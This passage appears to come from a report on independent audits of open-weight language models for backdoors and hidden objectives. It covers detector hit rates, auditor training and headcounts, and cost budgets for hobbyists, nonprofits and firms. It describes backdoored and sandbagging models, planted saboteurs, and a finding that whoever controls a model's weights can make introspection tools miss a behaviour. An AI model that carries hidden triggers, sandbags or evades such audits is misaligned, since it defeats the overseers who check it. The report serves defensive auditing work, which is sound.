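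False alarms do less harm when the auditor can check them. The Microsoft scanner produces a candidate trigger, which the auditor can add to the start of new prompts to see whether the model misbehaves. A confession from an introspection adapter is harder to check because it may not include when the behaviour appears. A second test helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose such a test catches 80 percent of bad models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. Of the 19 models flagged in the table's second row, it would flag about seven bad ones and, on average, 0.5 clean ones.

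The value of a clean result depends mostly on the hit rate. If $p$ is the share of models that are bad, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p\,(1-h)}{p\,(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With the scanner's hit rate of 88 percent, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent. With the 22 percent success rate on AuditBench's hardest models and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.82 percent. A clean result doesn't lower the chance at all if the hit rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate.

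Nobody knows which hit rate to use in the formula for a released model. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected all 12 of their backdoored Phi-4-mini models but only four of six built on a small distilled Qwen. Two other scanners did worse on these models than their developers had reported for other models, and one detected none of the six Qwen models. The hit rate may be even lower for backdoors triggered by a subject or a tone, such as the Harry Potter backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues made. In May 2026, Merrill and Medley found that someone who controls a model's weights can make introspection adapters miss a behaviour.

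An auditor can at least avoid relying on one favourable figure. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models, including the distilled ones. At 16 bits, the Gemma-based models take about 2 GB each and the OLMo-based ones about 3 GB, so a hobbyist with one gaming card could measure how much a tool's hit rate changes with the type of training. Larger models may give different results. To measure false alarms, the auditor needs many models that are probably clean. If a tool raises no alarm on 300 of them, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1 percent. Hugging Face has enough fine-tuned versions of the popular base models for this, and any alarms would be worth investigating anyway.

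## The skills an audit takes and who has them

Renting the hardware to apply most of these methods to a single model costs less than a day of a skilled person's time. That person has to set up the model, run the tools, form hypotheses, rule out artefacts and write a report that will hold up if the developer disputes it. Setting up the model and running the tools is mostly programming, which a beginner can learn in weeks. The other tasks depend more on judgement and take months to learn.

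### What each task requires

To load a model, an auditor needs basic Python, some PyTorch and enough arithmetic to choose the right hardware. To run the tools sensibly, they also need to know what activations are and what each tool does with them. In a guide for newcomers, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda of Google DeepMind lists four techniques that a beginner should be able to code on a small model: linear probes, SAEs, collecting the passages that most activate a feature, and activation patching. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Beginners need to know how to use an SAE but not how to train one.

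One of the guide's exercises is to build a steering vector for happiness from 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then have a language model rate how happy GPT-2's steered replies sound. Nanda warns that the first token of a prompt often has abnormal activations, so the student should leave it out of the average. Someone who didn't know this, or who tried only one steering strength, could easily conclude that steering doesn't work.

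The mathematics is mainly linear algebra. In an older guide, Nanda and Smith write that most people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need.

Forming hypotheses is harder to teach. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, and advises trying another approach after two hours without learning anything. Forming hypotheses also takes knowledge of the subject. AuditBench's investigator agent saw features for competitive programming but never tested whether the model cheated. An auditor looking for political bias has to know which events and names are contested, and a human-rights organisation may have staff who know this better than most machine-learning researchers. It could reasonably pair one of them with a programmer instead of looking for one person with both skills.

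The auditor has to rule out artefacts by thinking of innocent explanations for a result and testing them, for example by running the same tool on the base model. Nanda warns newcomers that "the default state of the world is that your research is false", and is sure of having co-authored at least one substantially false paper in the past year or two. Before accusing a company, a group should therefore have someone outside the project try to disprove the result.

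Nanda recommends building a paper around one to three claims and the evidence for each. An audit report should also describe the checks that found nothing and include enough code for the developer to repeat the measurements.

### How long the skills take to learn

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a course in London that teaches the programming side in four or five weeks and pays for participants' travel and housing. Its interpretability week includes probes, SAEs and activation oracles. When ARENA surveyed the 26 people who finished in June 2026, they estimated that learning that week's material on their own would have taken them 2.4 weeks on average, and the introductory week on neural networks 2.6 weeks. The two estimates add up to five weeks, or 200 hours at 40 hours a week. Nanda's guide also gives 200 hours as the most anyone should spend on the basics before starting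 to do research.

Most people would probably take longer. The course had 571 applicants, and 12 of the 26 who finished held doctorates or were working towards one. Even so, some said they got through only about half of the interpretability material. Their average rating of their own interpretability skills rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 out of 10, but this measures confidence, not their ability to audit a model. Some wanted clearer guidance in the week on testing models about what makes a test strong, including baselines and statistical significance, which auditors need to rule out artefacts.

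One participant said the course helped mainly by providing structure and motivation, rather than by speeding up learning. Hobbyists have to provide their own structure and motivation, though ARENA runs an online group for people who study its material independently. A hobbyist studying ten hours a week would need 20 weeks for the basics alone.

After the basics, Nanda recommends two to four weeks of small projects of one to five days each. One of his suggestions, playing with the model organisms from Cywiński and colleagues, would suit a future auditor well. Many people then join a mentoring programme. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, ran for 10 weeks in autumn 2026. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four write a paper in 13 weeks under an experienced supervisor. Nanda was surprised by how much a weekly meeting with a mentor helped, and says that newcomers often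 publish at a top conference after a few months in MATS.

The times in the table are estimates based on these programmes and on Nanda's guide. They are for someone who already knows some Python and studies full-time.

| Task | What the auditor has to know | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the model | PyTorch, memory and precision, chat templates | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Running the tools | How transformers work, probes, SAEs, steering | 2 to 3 weeks |
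| Forming hypotheses | Quick experiments, the subject of the suspected behaviour | 2 to 4 weeks for a start |
| Ruling out artefacts and writing the report | Controls, statistics, earlier research, clear writing | 10 to 13 weeks with a mentor |

That adds up to about four or five months. Someone with this training could probably audit a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, but a flagship model would be harder. The strongest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which Nanda advises beginners to avoid because they need more and larger GPUs. According to the guide, its curriculum is often enough for academic groups, but most companies expect much stronger engineering, which takes far longer to learn.

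### How many people can do it

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, a number growing by 21 percent a year. The estimate lists 40 at Anthropic, all under interpretability. The figures for Google DeepMind (30) and OpenAI (15) cover all technical safety work, so the estimate doesn't show how many interpretability researchers the labs have in total.

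Outside the labs, the nine groups that McAleese classes under interpretability had 82 people. More than half worked at two organisations, Goodfire (29) and Transluce (15). David Bau's group at Northeastern University had 12, and Decode, which runs Neuronpedia, had two. Some of the 82 don't do anything like auditing. The eight at Timaeus, for example, study how models develop during training.

These figures are rough. McAleese describes them as intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noted that McAleese had repeatedly revised past totals upwards and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher. If the 82 grew at the same 21 percent a year, these groups would have about 100 people by December 2026, or up to about 200 if the second commenter is right. Introducing a 2025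 interview with Nanda, Wiblin similarly said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

Other organisations have people with related skills. McAleese counted 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, and classed all three organisations under model evaluation. The institute's sandbagging game shows that some of its staff can use white-box methods, but a government body is not free to help everyone who asks.

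Training is concentrated in a few places. LASR Labs and ARENA share a building in London with Apollo. MATS has offices in London and Berkeley and accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases. A civil-society group elsewhere would probably have to work with its auditors remotely.

### Where graduates go and what they earn

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* says that 631 people had taken part in the programme by September 2026, up from 446 in its earlier call for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS made about 120 offers for that cohort and has since moved to three cohorts a year. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 people a year, but some of them would work on policy, biosecurity and other subjects. In McAleese's headcount, about a fifth of technical staff were in organisations classed under interpretability. If the same share of MATS fellows worked on interpretability, the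 programme would add about 70 people a year who can work with a model's internals. The true number is probably lower, because McAleese's technical headcount leaves out policy work, which some MATS fellows do.

ARENA trained 55 people in 2026, including the 29 it counted in its January course. Adding them to the MATS figure would count some people twice, because ARENA's graduates often go on to MATS or LASR Labs.

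MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and LASR Labs says that 90 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo and Goodfire. Some LASR Labs alumni work at the EU office that oversees the AI Act. About a tenth of MATS alumni have helped found organisations, including Apollo and Timaeus. In a 2024 MATS survey, three early alumni said they worked on making AI more capable, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic.

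Labs have hired several people who could otherwise have done outside audits. Johannes Treutlein, who led Anthropic's test with the overt saboteurs, was a MATS fellow in 2022. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, joined Google DeepMind and led the work on Gemma Scope 2. Others stay outside the labs, including Joseph Bloom, another former MATS fellow. He wrote SAELens and now heads the UK institute's model transparency team, which published the sandbagging game.

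Pay partly explains why people leave for the labs. MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 (equivalent to $60,000 a year), and LASR Labs will pay £15,000 for its 13 weeks from January 2027 (equivalent to £60,000 a year). Both also provide benefits such as meals. Frontier labs advertise research jobs at several times those rates. Nonprofit salaries vary more, and there seems to be no published survey comparing them with the labs'. A small group that can pay only about as much as a fellowship should expect to attract people early in their careers, who may leave after a year or two.

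MATS also gave each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, or about $18,000 over 10 weeks. By the earlier estimate, that is enough to build an introspection adapter for Llama 3.3 70B three times. A trainee can therefore have more computing power than a civil-society group that wants to hire them.

An outside group may do better to recruit people the programmes turned away. For the technical research track in summer 2026, MATS ranked applicants with

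$$\text{score} = 0.50\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S, \qquad T = 0.50\,M + 0.30\,P + 0.20\,A$$

where $R$ is research skill, $S$ is soft skills such as communication, and $T$ combines machine-learning engineering $M$, software engineering $P$ and mathematics $A$. Research skill therefore counted for half of the score and mathematics for only 7 percent. About 600 applicants on this track reached the final stage. Since MATS made about 120 offers across all its tracks, at least 480 of them must have gone without one. Some surely found other jobs, and language models did the scoring, so reaching the final stage is no proof of skill.

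Nanda thinks the best evidence of an applicant's ability is good published research. A group without an expert to judge that research could give each applicant a small AuditBench model and a week to investigate it. The group knows which behaviour was planted in the model, so it can see how each applicant deals with false leads. It should first check that the model shows this behaviour clearly, since many small AuditBench models don't.

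### Who writes the auditing papers

Much of the recent research on auditing comes from students and fellows. Pando, by Zhong and colleagues, has five authors, all from Carnegie Mellon University. Szablewski and colleagues compared ways of making model organisms, and four of the five were at LASR Labs. Minder and colleagues' toolkit for comparing models came partly from EPFL, a Swiss university. These papers are good evidence that people can do serious auditing research without working at a frontier lab.

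The labs are still often involved. LASR Labs lists Stefan Heimersheim, the fifth author on its study, as a supervisor under FAR.AI and Google DeepMind. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* had two lead authors at the University of Freiburg, and MATS and German public funders paid for the work, but Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind, Arthur Conmy, advised the lead authors. Another author, Bartosz Cywiński, was a MATS fellow at the time and is now listed by LASR Labs under Google DeepMind. Some fellows work within a lab's own programme, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, whose work on SAEs appears in the same collection of research notes as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improvements to the Jacobian lens.

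Lab mentors don't make the results untrustworthy. Several of these papers found that popular interpretability tools added little, which reflects poorly on the labs that developed them. The Freiburg team also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and reported changes that Google hadn't documented, such as tables appearing in 13.9 percent of replies instead of 0.7 percent. It's less clear what would happen if a fellow found something damaging about a mentor's employer. An audit group should at least disclose its ties to labs, and could ask someone without such ties to review the findings.

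Writing a paper about auditing methods is also easier in one way than auditing a suspect model, because the researchers usually know what they planted in the model they're testing. The Freiburg team says its methods haven't had enough testing to serve as standalone audits.

### How far AI agents can replace skill

AI agents can already do much of the programming. They can install software, adapt a script to a new model and run the same tool on a hundred checkpoints. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that the MATS fellows from six months earlier were much better than those from a year earlier, and credited much of the improvement to better language models. One fellow, using GPT-5, took a day to build a working agent for comparing models. Models have become much stronger since then, so a programmer with an agent's help might need days instead of weeks to set up the model and run the tools.

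It is harder to show that agents can replace judgement. Pando reports one of the few tests in which an agent tried to improve interpretability methods. The agent ran 78 experiments, which took about 20 minutes and cost about $8 each. A person running two a day would have needed about eight working weeks. But the agent improved very little on the best existing method. It may have lacked good ideas, or there may have been little left to find. A human team working on the same problem could have helped show which.

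Agents have shown poor judgement during audits. Anthropic's 2025 agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis, and AuditBench's agent sometimes misread good evidence. Language models also tend to favour their own output, so having a second agent review the first one's work is a weak substitute for a human reviewer.

Better tools can make up for some lack of expertise. In the auditing game, descriptions of activations in words helped Anthropic's newer agent. Pooling the reports of many agents also helped in the original game. An outside group could likewise run ten investigations with agents and have a person read all ten reports. That person would still have to recognise the right answer, as the researcher did in Anthropic's test with the saboteurs.

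The most useful test for outsiders would compare what experienced auditors find in an unfamiliar model with what beginners using an agent find in the same model. No such test seems to exist yet. Until one does, it makes sense to let agents set up the model and run the tools, and to have at least one person on the team who can tell when the output is wrong.

### New demand for auditors

Companies will soon be looking for auditors too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The companies have to choose their auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

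Illinois will add to the demand. It is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These audits may not involve much interpretability. An auditor can check a company's internal controls by reading documents and interviewing staff, which is work for accountants, lawyers and security specialists. But if the auditors for each of the six companies wanted five people who can examine a model's internals, they would need 30 in total. That is 15 to 30 percent of the estimated 100 to 200 people in independent interpretability groups.

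Training can't fill such a gap by the December deadline. The next LASR Labs programme ends on 9 April 2027, and someone who started learning the basics in December 2026 would finish around then or a little later. But there is enough time to train people before the Illinois audits begin, if the programmes find enough mentors and the labs don't hire most of the graduates.

Civil-society groups would have to compete with these better-paid jobs. They could also lose access to people who take such jobs, since a company may require its auditors to keep what they learn confidential. Google, Meta and OpenAI all release open-weight models, but someone paid to audit one of these companies may not be free to investigate its models for anyone else.

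## Budgets for a hobbyist, a civil-society group and a small firm

An outside audit requires paying for rented GPUs, a commercial model to act as investigator, and people's time. Time is by far the largest cost unless people work for free. Nobody seems to have published the accounts of such an audit, so the hours in the three budgets below are estimates. Prices are from late 2026, in US dollars.

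### What an investigator run costs

AuditBench's agent writes 25,000 tokens in a run, but most of its cost comes from reading. After every tool result, the agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the commercial model. The provider charges much less for the repeated part if it is still in a cache. Suppose the agent generates $G$ tokens, gets $T$ tokens from its tools and makes $n$ calls. The cost is then roughly

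$$C = G\,p_{\text{out}} + (G+T)\,p_{\text{write}} + \frac{n}{2}\,(G+T)\,p_{\text{read}}$$

where the three prices are for generating a token, storing it in the cache and reading it back. The factor is $n/2$ because the conversation is on average half its final length.

A plausible run has 50 calls. Two of them each send a batch of 100 automated prompts and return about 20,000 tokens per batch. The other 48 are ordinary chat calls that return about 400 tokens each. The total is roughly 60,000 tokens of tool output and 2.1 million tokens of repeated reading. The table uses the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

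| Investigator | Generating | Storing | Rereading | Total per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, as in AuditBench | $0.13 | $0.11 | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.50 | $0.43 | $0.43 | $1.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.00 | $0.85 | $0.43 | $2.28 |

Having a second model write the 200 automated prompts adds at most a few cents. Without the cache, a run with Opus 5.5 would cost about $9. The cheapest cache lasts five minutes, so a slow target model can raise the cost. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and a third large batch would put this run over that limit.

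Published costs are similar to these estimates. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an audit with Claude Sonnet 4 took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the formula gives $1.33 for a 50-call run with that model. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that checking one benchmark task with Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $0.60 on average, and credits caching for the low price.

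Sheshadri and colleagues call their agent expensive to run, but they ran it 11,648 times to compare 13 sets of tools. At $0.44 per run, that would cost over $5,000. Someone auditing one model needs perhaps 20 to 200 runs. The researchers also used a cheaper method that outsiders could copy, in which they put all of a tool's output into a single prompt and asked for ten guesses. Reading 60,000 tokens that way with Haiku 4.5 costs six cents.

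### A hobbyist with one gaming card

Suppose a hobbyist owns a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and is suspicious of a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from a public base model. The card can run the model at 8 bits. For comparisons at 16 bits, the hobbyist rents a 48 GB card at the price listed in Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*.

| Item | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 60 hours at 400 watts, $0.25 per kilowatt-hour | $6 |
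| Rented RTX A6000 | 10 hours at $0.69 | $7 |
| Online storage for both models | 56 GB for a month at $0.07 per GB | $4 |
| Investigator (Claude Opus 5.5) | 20 runs at $1.35 | $27 |
| Hobbyist's time | 60 hours, unpaid | $0 |
| Total | | $44 |

Ten of the investigator's runs should be on the base model, to show which guesses the agent would make anyway.

This budget covers automated prompting, the Activation Difference Lens and a comparison of the two sets of weights. If the uploader has published the fine-tuning data, running influence functions over six million tokens would add about $3. If not, the hobbyist can do little to explain where a behaviour came from. Training a natural language autoencoder for the model would cost close to $900, or 20 times the rest of the budget. A public introspection adapter exists for Qwen3 14B, but it performed poorly on AuditBench, so it is a last resort.

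The hobbyist's first limit will be skill. A beginner needs about 200 hours to learn the basics, more than three times as long as the audit itself takes, and will still have had little practice in ruling out artefacts. It would be sensible for the hobbyist to publish the code and a modest description of the finding, and to let someone more experienced test the finding before anyone names the uploader.

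### A civil-society group with a part-time specialist

The group in this example is suspicious of a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, perhaps one that a public body uses to answer citizens' questions. The group's specialist works half-time for 13 weeks. The hourly rates are rough guesses at what a nonprofit would pay, including the employer's costs.

| Item | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two H100s | 120 hours at $5.90 | $708 |
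| Storage | 800 GB for three months at $0.07 per GB | $168 |
| Crosscoder | 66 GPU-hours | $195 |
| Investigator (Claude Opus 5.5) | 100 runs at $1.35 | $135 |
| Petri | 318 conversations at about $0.09 | $30 |
| Specialist | 260 hours at $60 | $15,600 |
| Expert on the suspected subject | 60 hours at $40 | $2,400 |
| Outside reviewer | 20 hours at $100 | $2,000 |
| Lawyer | 10 hours at $300 | $3,000 |
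| Total | | $24,236 |

The number of Petri conversations comes from AuditBench, where Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 106 instructions three times, for up to 15 turns each time. The group should write its own instructions rather than reuse these.

Machines and model calls make up only 5 percent of the total, so choosing the wrong supplier hardly matters. Runpod charges $2.89 an hour for one version of the H100 and $4.39 for a faster one, and using the faster one throughout would add about $350. Another price rise like the one SemiAnalysis found in one-year H100 contracts would add less than $300 to the cost of the two H100s.

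Because the model is derived from Llama 3.3 70B, the group can download an SAE, an activation oracle and an introspection adapter, and it has a trusted base for comparison. It can't use training-data attribution unless the developer publishes the data. The budget would change for a 70-billion-parameter model whose developer released only the finished version, because the group would have no trusted base, and building an introspection adapter without one would be pointless.

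If the group audits Llama, the specialist's time runs out first. The 260 hours available are little more than the blue team had in the UK institute's sandbagging game, and they must also cover writing the report. So the group should choose one or two suspected behaviours at the start instead of searching for anything odd. A group with more money should hire a second specialist rather than pay for faster GPUs.

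### A small firm and a model with no tools

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test for the small firm's budget because it seems to have no public sparse autoencoder (SAE). The firm can at least compare it with its predecessor, K3.

However, the comparison is less useful than it sounds. Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro with large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and replaced some of its full attention layers with a sparser kind (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese news site IT Home). The new layers may have no matching matrices in K3 to subtract. The broad training is also likely to leave only a faint trace for the Activation Difference Lens to detect. A crosscoder is more promising, since it doesn't need matching matrices.

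| Item | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the recording software to work | 100 hours on eight B300s at $85 | $8,500 |
| Prompting, and running K3 for comparison | 60 hours on the same machines | $5,100 |
| SAE for one layer | Two recording runs, storage, ten training attempts, labels | $5,800 |
| Crosscoder for K3 and K3.1 Pro | 200 million tokens through half of each model, plus storage | $1,100 |
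| Five model organisms | 24 hours on the eight B300s, plus $300 to write the training data | $2,300 |
| Storage for both models | 3 TB for three months at $0.05 per GB | $450 |
| Investigator (Claude Fable 5.2) | 200 runs at $2.28 | $460 |
| Two engineers | Three months each, at $200,000 a year | $100,000 |
| Outside review and legal advice | | $10,000 |
| Total | | $133,710 |

The firm's SAE costs much more than the one for Llama, mainly because the firm has to run a far bigger model. According to Moonshot AI, each K3 activation has a width of 7,168 numbers. If K3.1 Pro kept that width, storing a billion activations would take 14 TB and cost about $720 a month. Once the activations are saved, each attempt to train the SAE costs only about $37. The budget covers two recording runs because the first will probably contain a mistake.

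Eight B300s can hold only one of the two models at a time at 4 bits, so the engineers have to run the models one after the other. If K3.1 Pro's files turn out to be stored at 8 bits, the model won't fit on eight B300s, and renting a second server would double most of the GPU costs. The firm should also read the licence before selling an audit, because Moonshot AI released the model under its own terms.

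The firm runs short of ready-made tools before anything else. The first, third, fourth and fifth items in the table are for making and testing tools. They come to $17,700, three-quarters of what the firm spends on machines and model calls, and would probably take up at least half of the engineers' time. The model organisms are worth the money because without them the firm couldn't tell its client how often its new tools work. The firm would need a second client before it could afford an introspection adapter, since the training models alone would cost about $16,000.

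A client who only wants to know how K3.1 Pro answers questions about a topic such as Taiwan doesn't need any of this. The firm could send automated prompts through an API and charge for a week or two of one engineer's time.

### Grants, free computing and help from labs

Some independent groups could easily afford these audits. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme run by TED. That would pay for 700 audits like the civil-society group's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the largest digital-rights groups, spends more than $10 million a year. A group with an annual budget of $300,000 would spend 8 percent of it on one audit and would probably need a grant.

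Grants of the right size have precedents. Manifund's appeal for TransformerLens was for a similar amount, and a single MATS fellow's computing allowance is almost 15 times what the civil-society group would spend on machines and model calls. Open Philanthropy partly funded the research on forbidden topics in DeepSeek's models. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so even philanthropic money can come with a connection to a lab.

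Governments also give researchers free computing time:

- In the US, the National AI Research Resource pilot, led by the NSF, accepts proposals from researchers at universities and nonprofits, and from some small companies with federal grants.
- The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.
- The EU's AI Factories offer time on public supercomputers to start-ups and small firms as well as to academics.

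These schemes don't suit the first two budgets well. A proposal that took the specialist 20 hours to write would cost the group $1,200, more than renting the GPUs, and the group would then have to wait for a decision. A hobbyist without an institution may not be eligible. Free time on suitable machines could save the small firm up to $20,000, but the firm would need to check that the scheme allows commercial work and has enough memory available at once for a model this size.

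OpenAI has also given researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research. Credits of $1,000 would cover all the investigator runs in any of the three budgets, which cost between $27 and $460. But at those prices, an auditor can cheaply avoid the conflict of interest that comes with accepting credits by paying for the runs. METR has refused payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

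Paying for the investigator doesn't remove every conflict of interest. In the third budget, a Claude model investigates a model from one of Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic's servers process the transcripts. The firm could repeat some runs with an open-weight investigator on its own machines and check whether the findings agree.

Privileged access to a closed model makes an evaluator more dependent than credits do. The lab decides who gets access and can end it, so the evaluator has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. An auditor with downloaded weights can keep working after a critical report, which is a good reason for small groups to start with open-weight models.

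### Sharing tools and audits

The third budget is high partly because the firm has to make everything itself. If it published its SAE, crosscoder, model organisms and recording code, the next auditor of K3.1 Pro could save most of the $17,700. The firm has little reason to publish them for free, since its competitors would benefit. Ten organisations could each contribute $2,000 to pay for the tools in advance, on the condition that everyone can use them.

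Sharing an audit saves even more, because staff time is the main cost. If 200 organisations that use the same 70-billion-parameter model split the cost of one audit, each pays about $120. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the leaderboard that IT Home cites, so many organisations may soon have the same questions about it.

Readers of a shared audit need to know that it covers their copy of the model. The auditor can publish a checksum for each file, such as a SHA-256 hash, for readers to compare with those of their own files. A SHA-256 hash is a 64-character string calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single weight changes it completely. An ordinary computer that reads a gigabyte a second can check Llama 3.3 70B in under three minutes and a 1.5 TB model in 25 minutes.

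The list should cover the chat template, system prompt and software as well as the weights, because changing any of them can change how a model behaves. The loading instructions for K3.1 Pro, for example, turn on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which allows Python code from the model's download page to run on the user's machine. An auditor should publish hashes of that code too, and run it on a machine that holds nothing sensitive.

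Checksums don't help people who use the model through an API, who can't see the files and have to trust the host. Quantised copies also have new hashes, which is inconvenient but correct, because quantising can change a model's behaviour, as it did with Perplexity's model. For a popular model, the auditor could test the two or three most downloaded versions and list them all. If someone later adds a LoRA adapter, the old report still applies to the base, and a new auditor can concentrate on what the adapter changed.

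Pooling has a serious drawback because everyone relies on the same audit, including its mistakes. If 200 organisations each ran a small audit, a few might find a rare trigger that a single team missed. Developers can also train models against published tools. A shared project should therefore keep some of its prompts and model organisms private, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work with different methods.

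### Who would pay and who could run it

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to please it, though the developer is the obvious source of money because it has the most to gain from a clean report. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

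A model's hidden objective is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so rechecking would be less reliable. The arrangement still seems worth copying. Developers, large users and foundations could pay into a fund, which would assign the auditors and pay them the same whatever they found. Hobbyists could send in suspicious models for free.

The fund could also test its auditors by occasionally giving them a new model organism without telling them it is one. Training one with 14 billion parameters on six million tokens takes less than an hour on an H100 and costs about $2, plus the cost of writing the data. The fund could then publish how many each auditor caught, which would help users judge auditors better than a list of qualifications would.

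None of the existing organisations is an ideal host. NDIF has the machines, but it depends on US government money, which could be awkward in an audit of a Chinese model or of one made for a US agency. The UK AI Security Institute has the skills, but it answers to a government that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Neuronpedia distributes many of the tools, though Anthropic helps fund it.

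A university consortium across several countries would probably be the easiest to trust, if no single funder provided more than a small share of its money. It could start by auditing one popular fine-tune of Llama 3.3 70B. Two teams working separately would cost about $48,000, and comparing their reports would show how closely two competent audits of the same model agree.
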